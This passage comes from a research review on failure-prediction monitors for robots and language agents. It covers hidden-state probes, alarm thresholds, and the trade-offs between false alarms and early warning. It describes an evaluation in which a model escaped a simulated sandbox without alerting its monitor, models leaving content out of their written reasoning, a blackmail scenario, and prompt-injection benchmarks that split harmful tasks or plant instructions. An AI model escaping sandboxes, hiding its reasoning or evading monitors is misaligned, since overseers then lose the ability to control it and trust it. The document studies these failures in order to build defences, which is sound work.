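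Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on held-out recordings. This limits how often the filter rejects familiar transitions, but it can't guarantee that the filter catches unfamiliar ones, because all the models may make the same wrong prediction.

A world model can predict the right success rate and still get individual failures wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests for this by running the same policies in a world model and in a reference environment (a simulator or a real robot). In one example, the robot fails while carrying an object in the world model, but in the reference environment it fails while placing the object.

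### Reading the policy's own hidden states

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) present VLA-TuG, a monitor that predicts failure directly from the policy's hidden states, without forecasting later states. It works with two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7.

Each time the policy chooses a short series of movements, VLA-TuG takes the hidden states from one layer of its vision-language backbone. It averages them separately over the tokens for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the three averages into a vector of 6,144 numbers. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step, processes these vectors in order. One output gives a failure score and another gives probabilities for ten failure modes, such as a bad grasp,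 a bad placement or no progress. During training, a third output learns to match a text description of what the robot is doing.

The training data contain 3,180 runs. A Gemini model labelled the onset and mode of each failure from the videos. From each failed run, Podolinsky and colleagues use only the part before the onset to train the monitor, so that it learns what precedes a failure instead of what a failed run looks like. On LIBERO-X, one of the test sets, the monitor caught more failures early with this labelling method than with the others they tried.

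The Learn-then-Test method sets the alarm threshold. For each candidate threshold, it counts how many successful held-out runs would raise an alarm and how many failed ones would raise one by the onset of failure. It keeps a threshold only if a statistical test supports both a false-alarm rate below one target and an early-detection rate above another. With a probability of at least 90%, every threshold it keeps meets both targets on new runs of the same kind. If no candidate passes, it returns no threshold.

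The monitor was trained and calibrated 14 times on LIBERO-X, with either different tasks held out as new or only a different random seed. The method returned no threshold in four to seven of these trials, depending on the target. When it returned one, both targets were always met on familiar tasks. On new tasks, where the guarantee doesn't apply, the false-alarm target was met in 40% to 86% of cases. A standard conformal method met it in at most 21%, but it always returns a threshold, so it couldn't skip the difficult cases.

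The scores in the next table are the percentage of failures the monitor caught by their onset, averaged over permitted false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE with an LSTM, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 34.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 51.2 |
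| LIBERO-X, new task | 67.9 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new combination of features | 67.0 | 47.0 | 41.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 |

The study's headline gain of 30% over the strongest competing learned monitor is for new skills, where the difference is about nine points. On new tasks with the real robot, neither monitor is much better than random. The study also counts an alarm as early if it sounds at the moment the failure begins, and the main results don't give the warning time in seconds.

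The monitor predicts the failure mode only roughly. On new LIBERO-X tasks, its balanced accuracy was up to 79% higher than that of a baseline that always guesses the most common mode. If all ten modes occur in the test, the baseline scores 10%, so the monitor reaches about 18% at best. Podolinsky and colleagues also show a few runs in which the alarm paused the robot and a corrective nudge led to success, but they present these as demonstrations and didn't measure how often such nudges work.

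Most monitors for vision-language-action models also predict failure directly. *VLA-Scope* (2026), for example, uses logistic regression on features of the actions so far and a running average of the policy's internal representations.

### What carries over to language models

Successful forecasts in robotics mostly predict what will happen in the world. ContactGuard, ReAP and Foresight all use an image encoder separate from the policy. SAFE and VLA-TuG monitor the policy's own hidden states but don't forecast them. So even the best robot results provide little evidence about whether forecasting a language model's own hidden states would work.

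Physical motion also makes a robot's future easier to predict than a language model's. An arm can move only a little between two camera frames, whereas Jaca and colleagues found that a single different token can change the course of a language model's run. A robot's outcome can still change suddenly, depending on whether a cup slips or stays in the gripper, for example. But ContactGuard can anticipate such moments from the command to close the gripper, while a language model's run can diverge at any token.

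Access to the planned actions may matter even more. A robot policy often plans a second or so of movement before carrying it out, and ReAP's predictor scored only 0.520 when trained without those plans. The closest equivalent for a language agent comes after it writes a tool call and before the software runs it, when a monitor could forecast what the call will do. The forecast would add little in the customer-records case, where the call already shows the recipient and the attachment, but it could help with a script whose effects are hard to see from its text.

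Latent safety filters suit language agents less well than robots. A moving arm can reach a state from which no action prevents a spill, but the customer-records agent can decline to send the email at any point before sending it. A value function based on the safest available action would therefore rate nearly every earlier state as safe, so a useful monitor has to estimate what the agent will probably do.

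Failures are also harder to recognise from the state alone. Spilled sweets are visibly a failure, but the same email can be a leak or a routine delivery depending on who gave permission, so a classifier of predicted states would need that information too.

The experimental methods transfer more easily to language agents. When ContactGuard would have stopped a grasp, the robot paused for five seconds and then continued, so Zheng and colleagues could see whether the alarm had been right. Researchers could also let a language agent continue after an alarm, in a sandbox where leaked emails reach nobody. They could also repeat ReAP's training experiment by training a failure probe to predict both outcomes and the next hidden state, then checking whether it catches more leaks than the same probe trained on outcomes alone.

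## Lead time, false alarms and accuracy

A monitor satisfies the fourth premise only if a single alarm threshold gives both early warnings and few false alarms. Most of the AUROCs reported so far can't show this, because AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold or on when an alarm comes. The language-model monitors in this section predict or detect the failure directly, but a monitor that first forecast hidden states would have to meet the same requirements.

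### Why AUROC can't show when an alarm comes

Let o be the onset of the failure, s_t the monitor's score at token t, and τ the threshold. The first alarm comes at token a, the first one with s_t ≥ τ. De Negri and colleagues use these quantities to define three tasks:

- Response classification: decide, once the response is complete, whether it contains a failure.
- Detection: decide at token t whether the failure is under way, that is, whether t ≥ o.
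- Early warning: decide at token t whether the failure is about to begin, that is, whether o − W ≤ t < o. In their experiments, the window W is 256 tokens.

If a is smaller than o, the lead time is o − a.

AUROC usually measures how well a detector classifies whole responses. Researchers reduce each response to its highest score, so a peak 200 tokens before the onset counts the same as one 2,000 tokens after it. De Negri and colleagues demonstrated this by altering the scores of three probes. When they kept only the highest score in each response, the AUROC stayed the same, but at most 2% of the first alarms on failing responses came before the onset. When they shuffled the scores within each response, the AUROC also stayed the same, but about 95% of the first alarms came before the onset.

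AUROC can also be high only because failing responses are long. If every token gets a random score, a 4,096-token response has an 89% chance (4,096/4,596) of having a higher peak score than a 500-token response. In this study, all the failing responses run to the 4,096-token limit and most healthy ones stop much sooner, so even random alarms have an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90.

### Calibrated alarms on repetition loops

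PREWARN, an evaluation protocol that De Negri and colleagues published in November 2026, evaluates the alarms themselves. It requires a score for each token, an annotated onset for each failure, and a limit on errors, such as false alarms on 5% of healthy responses. The researchers use validation data to find the lowest threshold that stays within this limit. They then apply the same threshold to the test data and compare each first alarm with the onset.

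One test of forecasting hidden states used repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the token limit. Three open models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each answered 3,630 prompts ten times. Another language model marked the first token of each loop, and people then checked every loop in the test data.

The table shows the results for linear probes at a 5% budget. The early-warning rate is the share of first alarms on looping responses that come before the onset. On the main test, the probes raise an alarm on at least 99% of loops, so the early-warning rate there is also roughly the share of all loops that they flag before the onset.

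| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the probe | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| AUROC of a rule that reads only the length | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Early-warning rate of the probe | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Early-warning rate of random alarms | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Early-warning rate of the best untrained formula | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Median first alarm of the probe | 172 tokens before onset | 137 tokens before onset | 108 tokens after onset |
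| Early-warning rate of the probe on new sources | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The length rule flags the last token of any response that reaches the limit. It classifies responses almost perfectly and never warns of anything.

The probes warn of most loops on Apertus and Llama. Their advantage over random alarms is larger than it appears in the table, because random alarms with the same budget reach only about a third of the loops. On Apertus, random alarms would warn of about 8% of all loops in time, compared with 66% for the probe. The untrained formulas measure how repetitive the text has been or how confident the model is, and most of these signs appear only after the loop starts. A trained text classifier would have been a harder baseline to beat, so the result doesn't show that a monitor needs the hidden states.

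On Mistral, the probe flags tokens just before a loop about as often as it flags much earlier tokens. Mistral's loops also leave less time for a warning. Half of them start by about token 410, compared with 820 on Apertus and 1,140 on Llama.

The last row of the table covers competitive programming and medical questions, which were not used in training or calibration. On all three models, the median first alarm came after the onset. But the probes raised false alarms on only about 0.3% of healthy responses, far below the 5% budget, so the fixed threshold was much stricter on these questions than intended. The early-warning rates are close to those on the original sources with a 1% budget (0.43, 0.18 and 0.08). The probes may therefore have kept much of their signal but lost their calibration. To correct this, an operator would need healthy responses from the new source.

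The measured lead time depends heavily on how the onset is annotated. On the new sources, the Apertus probe's median first alarm came 68 tokens before the onsets marked by the language model, but 33 tokens after the onsets corrected by people. Some of the uncorrected onsets were hundreds of tokens late, which made late alarms look early.

De Negri and colleagues also trained small adapters in the layers below the probe, which requires a second pass through those layers. On Apertus, the probe with adapters flagged 52% of the 256 tokens before the onset, while the ordinary probe flagged 19%. The early-warning rate rose only from 0.66 to 0.70, because many of the extra flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm.

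Response length could explain part of the probes' success. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after most healthy responses have ended, so a probe that detected only length would warn of many loops. All the probes flag tokens in healthy responses more often as the responses get longer. On Apertus, length probably doesn't explain everything, because the adapted probes flag tokens more often well before a loop than at any of the first 2,048 positions of healthy responses. On Llama, they flag tokens in long healthy responses as often as they do well before a loop. A stricter test would compare looping responses only with healthy responses to the same prompt that are still running at the same token. Ten responses per prompt should sometimes be enough for this comparison.

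### The Apertus probe on 1,000 responses

About 3.2% of Apertus's test responses loop, or 32 in every 1,000. The probe would warn of about 21 of those 32 in time. It would also raise false alarms on 5.6% of the 968 healthy responses, or about 54. The same calculation for the other two budgets shows the benefit of a looser threshold.

| False-alarm budget | Loops warned of in time | Loops flagged only after onset | Loops missed | False alarms | Median first alarm |
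|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 18 | 1 | 14 | 38 tokens after onset |
| 5% | 21 | 11 | 0 | 54 | 172 tokens before onset |
| 10% | 24 | 8 | 0 | 104 | 253 tokens before onset |

Raising the budget from 1% to 5% gives eight more timely warnings and 40 more false alarms. Raising it further to 10% adds only three more timely warnings and another 50 false alarms.

The strictest setting may well be the best for repetition loops. The median Apertus loop would fill more than 3,200 tokens, so stopping it 38 tokens after the onset still avoids about 99% of the waste. The same delay could be too long for the customer-records agent, which needs only one tool call to email the data out. Lead time is easier to measure for loops because they have a clear onset, but it matters little for them.

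### Longer leads and more false alarms

Reasoning models can get stuck in loops of whole statements, repeatedly doubting and restarting the same argument. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) averaged the last-layer hidden states of each sentence and trained a linear classifier to distinguish loops from normal reasoning. Although the classifier was trained as a detector, its score often rises before the text repeats word for word. At that stage, the sentences' hidden states already cycle through the same few regions.

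To turn the scores into alarms, Duan and colleagues use the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)

Here x_i is the score of sentence i and r is the average score on healthy runs. If x_i − r takes the values 1, −2, 2, 2 and 1, the sum goes 1, 0, 2, 4, 5. The sum builds up when several scores in a row are high, but lower scores soon cancel out a single high one. The alarm goes off when the sum stays above a threshold for a set number of sentences. With a threshold of 3 and a requirement of two sentences, the alarm would go off at the fifth sentence.

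On eight models, this method caught 64% to 76% of loops before the repetition began, with average lead times of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens. It raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of healthy runs, about five times the rate in the PREWARN test.

Duan and colleagues' lead times are roughly ten times those of the PREWARN probes, but the two studies measure them differently. Duan and colleagues average only over loops they caught in time, so late alarms can't lower the figure, whereas the PREWARN medians include late alarms. They also measure back from the start of verbatim repetition. Arguably, the failure begins earlier, when the model starts repeating itself in different words, and counting from that point would shorten the lead times.

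The test sets used problems designed to provoke loops and contained about as many loops as healthy runs. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the method caught 76% of loops early with a false-alarm rate of 28%. With 50 loops and 50 healthy runs, those rates give 38 timely warnings and 14 false alarms. But on a graduate-level benchmark, this model had statement loops on only 6.25% of questions. If the same rates applied there, 2,000 questions would produce 95 timely warnings and 525 false alarms.

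When the sum did not have to stay high for several sentences, the method caught 72% to 86% of loops early, but false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%. De Negri and colleagues tried a similar requirement, recalibrating the threshold each time to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the first alarms came no earlier. This suggests that waiting for several high scores works much like raising the threshold.

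### Reacting to a change and anticipating one

CUSUM comes from quickest-detection theory, the theory of how soon an alarm can follow a change in a stream of data. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies it to language models. The data are 33 features of each token, such as its probability and how well the text agrees with the source document. These features follow one distribution, P₀, while the text is faithful to the source and another, P₁, once the model starts to make things up.

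Two numbers determine the shortest possible average delay. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P₁ from P₀, which measures how much evidence each token after the change provides on average. The other, γ, is the average number of faithful tokens between false alarms. When false alarms are rare, the bound is approximately

average delay ≥ ln γ / D

With D at about 3.5 and one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound on the delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Making false alarms 100 times rarer only doubles this delay, because it grows with the logarithm of γ. CUSUM approaches the bound if each step adds the exact log-likelihood ratio of the two distributions, but in practice nobody knows these distributions.

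Real detectors are much slower. On 2,700 responses, 943 of them with a hallucination, Itkin's recurrent detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to react and caught only 24% to 30% of the onsets. A hallucinated passage lasts about 11 tokens on average, so the alarm tends to come around its end. The detectors performed this poorly even with a generous allowance of one false alarm per 100 tokens, or roughly one per typical response of about 120 tokens.

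The theory also explains why warning before a change is a different problem. In this model, the features follow P₀ until the onset whether or not a hallucination is coming. An alarm in the ten tokens before the onset is therefore no more likely than in any other ten faithful tokens. To do better, a monitor needs a precursor, an earlier change at some token c after which the features follow a third distribution. The same bound then applies to the precursor, so the average lead can be at most roughly

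(o − c) − ln γ / D_c

where D_c is the evidence per token that the precursor provides. Suppose it starts 100 tokens before the onset and D_c is 0.1. With one false alarm per 1,000 tokens, the delay is at least 69 tokens, which leaves a lead of 31. With one per 10,000 tokens, the delay is at least 92, and the lead shrinks to 8.

In the PREWARN results, the probes flag a growing share of tokens as the loop approaches on Apertus and Llama, which is consistent with a gradual precursor. On Mistral, the share stays flat until the loop begins. There may be no precursor if a single sampled token starts the loop.

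### Repeated chances to raise a false alarm

False alarms add up over an agent's steps just as they do over tokens. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a failure-free run is 23% for 5 steps, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. Limiting false alarms to 5% of failure-free 20-step runs would require a rate of about 0.26% per step.

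Steps in the same run are rarely independent. A topic that triggers a false alarm at one step may trigger one at every step. In the extreme case, a false alarm rate of 5% per step comes entirely from the same 5% of runs, so the rate per run is also 5%. The actual rate per run is between 5% and the sum of the rates for all the steps, and can't be calculated from the rate per step alone. The threshold therefore has to be calibrated on whole runs, as in PREWARN.

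### High AUROC under a fixed alarm budget

Gao also tested how many cases monitors catch under such budgets, using monitors that combine probes on hidden states with predictors that read the text. One monitor recognised high-stakes prompts with an AUROC of 0.957. It caught 64% of them when its threshold was set for at most 5% false alarms, and 74% when the limit was 10%. Another predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72% of them at the 5% limit and 78% at the 10% limit.

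Part of this gap comes from cautious thresholds. With a false-alarm budget of 5%, the two monitors raised false alarms on only 0.7% and 2.4% of the negative cases. Gao requires 95% confidence that the true rate is within the budget, which takes many healthy examples. The strictest choice is to set the threshold at the highest score among m healthy calibration cases. If the true false-alarm rate at some threshold were 5%, all m cases would stay below it with probability 0.95^m, which drops below 5% only once m reaches 59. The high-stakes test had 69 calibration cases, so the rule had to use the highest score at the 5% budget. One agent test had 23, too few for the rule to set a threshold.

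The rest of the gap arises because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. Suppose 8% of healthy runs score above every failing run, and the other 92% score below every failing run. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that allows at most 5% false alarms is higher than every failing run's score, so it catches none of them.

Gao found a similar result on an agent benchmark, where a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. Other monitors had thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms but raised them in 19% to 20% of cases. The calibration cases evidently differed from the test cases, and a confidence guarantee can't correct for that difference.

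### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Hospitals have longer experience with this kind of monitor. The Epic Sepsis Model uses electronic health records to score a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, using each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times.

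| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before clinicians also showed signs of suspecting it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign that sepsis was suspected. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria. Before those orders, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient.

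Kamran and colleagues attribute this kind of drop to label leakage. The model's inputs include treatments, so its score can rise because a doctor has ordered antibiotics. The resulting alarm may come hours before the recorded onset but give the doctor no new information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues more generally that lead time before a recorded event doesn't show that a model was ahead of the clinicians. An agent monitor could have the same problem if its alarm went off only after the email tool had warned about personal data.

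The cut-offs also bias the comparison. Half the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. The sepsis patients therefore had far fewer scores to take the maximum from, which lowers the AUROC and may help explain why it was below 0.5. This is the same length effect as in the repetition loops, but in the opposite direction. A fair comparison would cut the records of patients without sepsis, or the healthy runs of an agent, at similar times.

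*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* also found late alarms in two county emergency departments, where the median lead time was zero minutes.

The second version of the model is much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria and 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians reacted. When it was right, it was ahead of the clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system. A model can therefore warn of sepsis early, and the stricter test can detect when it does.

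False alarms remain the main problem. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Measured performance is worse when every score counts separately instead of only the highest one per patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the same 31,951 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. Wong and colleagues also calculated that staff would have to check between 24 and 69 high scores, depending on the health system, to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours.

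## Anticipating harmful actions by language agents

An agent writes its tool calls as text, and they have no effect until the surrounding software runs them. If the failure is an action, such as emailing the customer records, an alarm can still prevent the harm after the agent has begun to write the call. Counted in tokens, the onset of the failure has passed, but the software can still block that call. An alarm meant to change the plan behind the call has to come some turns earlier.

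A monitor that counts in turns has less data than one that counts in tokens. A token-level probe can check for a trend at 4,000 points in a 4,000-token reply, whereas an agent run may offer only ten. Each turn also brings in a tool result that no earlier hidden state could contain. Steps that are harmless individually may be harmful together, as in the customer-records run. Nobody can unsend an email, so a missed leak usually does far more harm than an unnecessary pause.

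Apparently nobody has yet used forecasts of an agent's hidden states to warn of harmful actions. The hidden-state monitors described here read the current state or evaluate a finished run. The monitors that do forecast later states represent those states as hand-made categories of visible behaviour.

### Less reasoning to read

Developers usually monitor an agent with another language model, which reads the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

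According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

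AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

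A model that solves a problem without writing out the steps still computes hidden states, so a probe might find in them what the written reasoning leaves out. This explains the current interest in hidden states, but it isn't evidence that probes work. Only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states, so most customers of commercial models can't use probes. Training can also weaken the signal a probe reads, so the probe needs retesting whenever the model changes.

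### Shifts between context segments

DART, a monitor from October 2026, tracks how an agent's hidden state shifts each time new material enters its context. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* describes the method. DART divides a run into segments, each consisting of a user message or tool result plus whatever the agent wrote since the previous one. At the end of each segment, it reads the last token's hidden state at one layer and scores the shift:

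r_i = (h_(i+1) − h_i) · u

Here u is a direction that separates shifts in attacks from shifts in harmless runs. DART adds up the scores, and the states in the middle cancel:

A_t = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_t = (h_(t+1) − h_0) · u

If the total exceeds a threshold, DART adds a reminder to the context before the agent writes its next action. The reminder quotes the highest-scoring segment and includes an instruction not to carry out that step. The researchers set the threshold so that about 10% of harmless calibration runs would exceed it.

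Because of the cancellation, the total depends only on the current hidden state and h_0, the state after the system prompt. Since h_0 is the same in every run with that prompt, DART is a linear probe on the current state, although its direction comes from shifts.

Adding up scores causes a problem if harmless segments don't average zero. On one benchmark, harmless segments in Qwen3-8B scored about −6 on average. After four of them the total would be −24, and a malicious instruction that scored +15 would raise it only to −9, which is still below the −6 after the first segment. An alarm set to catch this attack would therefore go off at the start of nearly every run. The fix was to remove from u the average harmless shift and the main directions in which harmless shifts vary. These directions mostly encode how far the run has progressed, whether a segment came from a user or a tool, and which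 tool it was. On that benchmark, the AUROC rose from 0.57–0.71 to 0.90–0.98, depending on the model.

DART was tested on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and two kinds of attack. MT-AgentRisk splits a harmful task into user requests that each look permissible. ASEval inserts harmful instructions into otherwise ordinary runs.

| | MT-AgentRisk | ASEval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 100% | 60–85% |
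| False alarms on harmless runs | 12% | 0% |
| Attack success without DART | 84% | 97% |
| Attack success with DART | 25% | 52% |
| Harmless runs without a refusal, before and after | 93%, 85% | 97%, 97% |

Each benchmark had 40 attacks and 40 harmless runs per model, so even with no false alarms in the test, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%.

An attack counts as successful if the agent's final reply isn't a refusal, whether or not the harmful action took place. On ASEval, an attack would count as successful even if the agent ignored the malicious instruction and finished the user's legitimate task, which may be why the starting success rate is as high as 97%. The reminder also tells the agent to say that it can't help, so some of the drop in the success rate may only show that agents follow the reminder.

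If a malicious instruction arrives in a tool result, DART reads the new state before the agent responds, so the alarm can precede the harmful action. But the study does not report how many actions in advance the alarm came. On ASEval, 84% to 87% of the flagged runs crossed the threshold at or after the first malicious segment, and some of these may have crossed it only after the agent had obeyed the instruction. The remaining alarms came before any malicious content appeared, so they were false alarms that happened to fall in attacked runs.

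On MT-AgentRisk, many alarms came after the first segment, the earliest possible point, before risk could build up over several turns. The opening requests of these attacks evidently already differ from those of the matching harmless conversations.

In a further experiment, the researchers placed different texts in the same kind of tool result. DART flagged none of the long harmless narratives, 100% of the malicious instructions, and 98% of the harmless instructions in the same wrapper. It therefore mostly detects inserted instructions, whether or not they are harmful. For the customer-records agent, a request for British spelling in a database note might set off the alarm almost as reliably as a request for a copy of the records.

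The leak in the customer-records run involves no attacker. On a benchmark where the unsafe act is likewise the agent's own choice, the AUROC was at best 0.65 to 0.71 on the more capable models and close to chance on the weakest. A more complex classifier that used several layers did no better. The researchers think that outside text changes the hidden states much more than a bad decision does, because a harmful tool call looks much like an ordinary one internally.

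### Judging finished runs

In September 2026, Jiao and Anderson found stronger internal signs of unsafe tool use, but they studied completed runs. They collected 180 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair had the same messages and the same final tool call, and differed only in the description of the called tool. In one pair, the agent passes a user's password to a login tool. The safe version of the tool names its inputs "username" and "password", while the unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" and explains neither.

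Given pairs of safe and unsafe agent runs, three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, ranked the unsafe run higher no more often than chance. Yet a single direction in the hidden states ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guard models and 98% in general-purpose models. It ranked only 54% correctly when the same edit was made to a tool the agent never called, so the signal depends on how the action relates to its tool. However, the benchmark labels a run "unsafe" when the tool's documentation is poor, and nobody ran the call to see whether it did harm.

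Jiao and Anderson then built a monitor, TACIT, that reads the hidden states of a language model as it processes the transcript of a complete run. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. Across six benchmarks, the best guard scored 62.3, a linear probe 80.7, and a version that combines several layers 86.2.

The advantage shrinks on unfamiliar data. When each benchmark was left out of training in turn, the best version of TACIT scored 65.7, compared with 61.1 for the best guard. One of these benchmarks, AgentDojo, labels a run unsafe if the agent carried out a task that an attacker planted. About 18% of its runs are unsafe, so a monitor that labeled every run safe would score 45. On AgentDojo, the versions of TACIT built on Llama-3.1-8B scored between 44.8 and 46.3, and those built on Qwen3-4B scored between 52.1 and 58.8.

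TACIT gives its verdict after the harmful action. An operator could run it on each partial transcript before the software carries out the next call, and at 40 milliseconds per verdict the delay would be acceptable, but Jiao and Anderson didn't test this. TACIT also uses the hidden states of the model that reads the transcript, rather than those of the agent. In one benchmark the agents included GPT-4o and o3-mini, whose hidden states TACIT never had access to. The results therefore show what can be detected from a record of the run, but provide little evidence about whether an agent's own hidden states predict what it will do next.

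### The situation or the action

According to the second premise, the traces must concern this run, not merely its topic or difficulty. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi report three failed attempts to find such traces. They tested whether an internal signal identifies harmful text or tool calls before the model generates them, using a different method on each of three models.

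One test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used the direction that best separates a fine-tuned version of the model from the original. It separated the two with an AUROC of 1.000, which shows that it identifies which version is running, but an operator already knows that. The direction stayed below its alarm threshold in all 143 contexts examined just before the model's turn, and in all 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe text. If the true alarm rate for these unsafe continuations were as high as 1%, the probability of seeing no alarms in 342 cases would be only about 3%.

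In one experiment, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the opening of an unsafe reply and trained probes on the last token of that opening. The probes identified the subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next had an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

As with malicious and harmless prompts, a probe can reach a score like this just by recognising the subject. To check for this, Fomin and colleagues trained probes on one subject and tested them on another. In five of the six combinations, the probes did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

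The Gemma-3-27B experiment used directions that represent emotions, in a scenario where the model can use a tool to commit blackmail. The directions made sense as descriptions of the text. But when two versions of the scenario began with the same words, their hidden states were indistinguishable until the wording differed, because attention never draws on later tokens. Changing the hidden states along the emotion directions affected behaviour, but comparisons with directions for cats, weather and sports weakened the case that the emotions were responsible.

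DART's 98% alarm rate on harmless instructions fits the same pattern. In both studies, the probes detected the situation much more reliably than they predicted the action that followed.

### Repeated attempts at one task

Having the same agent attempt the same task many times is the cleanest way to separate what is particular to a run from what comes from its setting. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this to study failures on programming tasks. Such failures are not harmful actions, but in both cases the question is whether anything in the early states distinguishes a run that will go wrong.

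One study used recorded runs by two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had each attempted 500 tasks ten times. The researchers cut every run after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, fed the original tokens back through the model, and trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state at four depths. At telling failed runs from successful runs of the same task, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.509 on Qwen and 0.513 on Laguna. Only one configuration, which reached 0.551 on Qwen, passed a test for statistical significance.

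A weak probe doesn't explain this result, because probing the hidden states identified the agent's software project almost perfectly, and the same procedure found a feature that the researchers had added to give away the outcome. With 142 usable tasks on Laguna, the researchers could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not one of 0.53.

Across all tasks, three simple measures of how long the run had been so far ranked failures better than the best probe at every cut, by 0.029 to 0.093. Within a task, they scored 0.502 to 0.503, so even these measures mostly reflected how hard the task was.

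Predictions improved as the runs went on. In a larger collection of runs by three Llama models, predictors that read the visible behaviour scored 0.517 within a task after two turns, 0.599 after ten and 0.653 after twenty. Predictions also seem to get worse as agents become more capable. Among 17 models on another benchmark, the weakest had a within-task AUROC of 0.832 and the two strongest 0.444 and 0.490. The models differ in other ways too, but the trend is discouraging for monitoring the most capable agents.

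Some published results on early prediction may be too high because of how researchers cut the runs. A monitor that reads "the first 25%" of each run gets a hint about the run's total length, which nobody knows while the agent is working. When researchers rebuilt one published method and cut runs this way, it scored 0.630 within a task. It scored 0.566 when they instead cut runs after a fixed number of turns, chosen so that the method read about the same amount of each run.

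These findings don't rule out a clear early sign of a leak. An agent may struggle with a programming task for many reasons that don't show up in its hidden states, while a decision to send raw records might show up more clearly. But none of the positive results above has passed this test, which is easy to copy. To apply it here, researchers would have an agent attempt the customer-feedback task repeatedly and compare, at the same turn, the runs that leak with those that don't.

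### Forecasts from visible actions

Some monitors forecast where a run is heading without looking inside the network. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe an agent's situation by the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this description into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The violated level is absorbing, so a run that reaches it can't leave.

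From 285 recorded runs, they estimated how often an agent moves from each level to each other level in one step. Elevated and critical carry the same 7% risk of an immediate violation, so for this purpose they can form a single level, "high". From the mild level, an agent stays put with a probability of 74%, moves to high with 13% and violates with 13%. From the high level, it stays there with 93% and violates with 7%. If F_n is the probability of a violation within n steps, then

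F_n(mild) = 0.13 + 0.74 · F_(n−1)(mild) + 0.13 · F_(n−1)(high)

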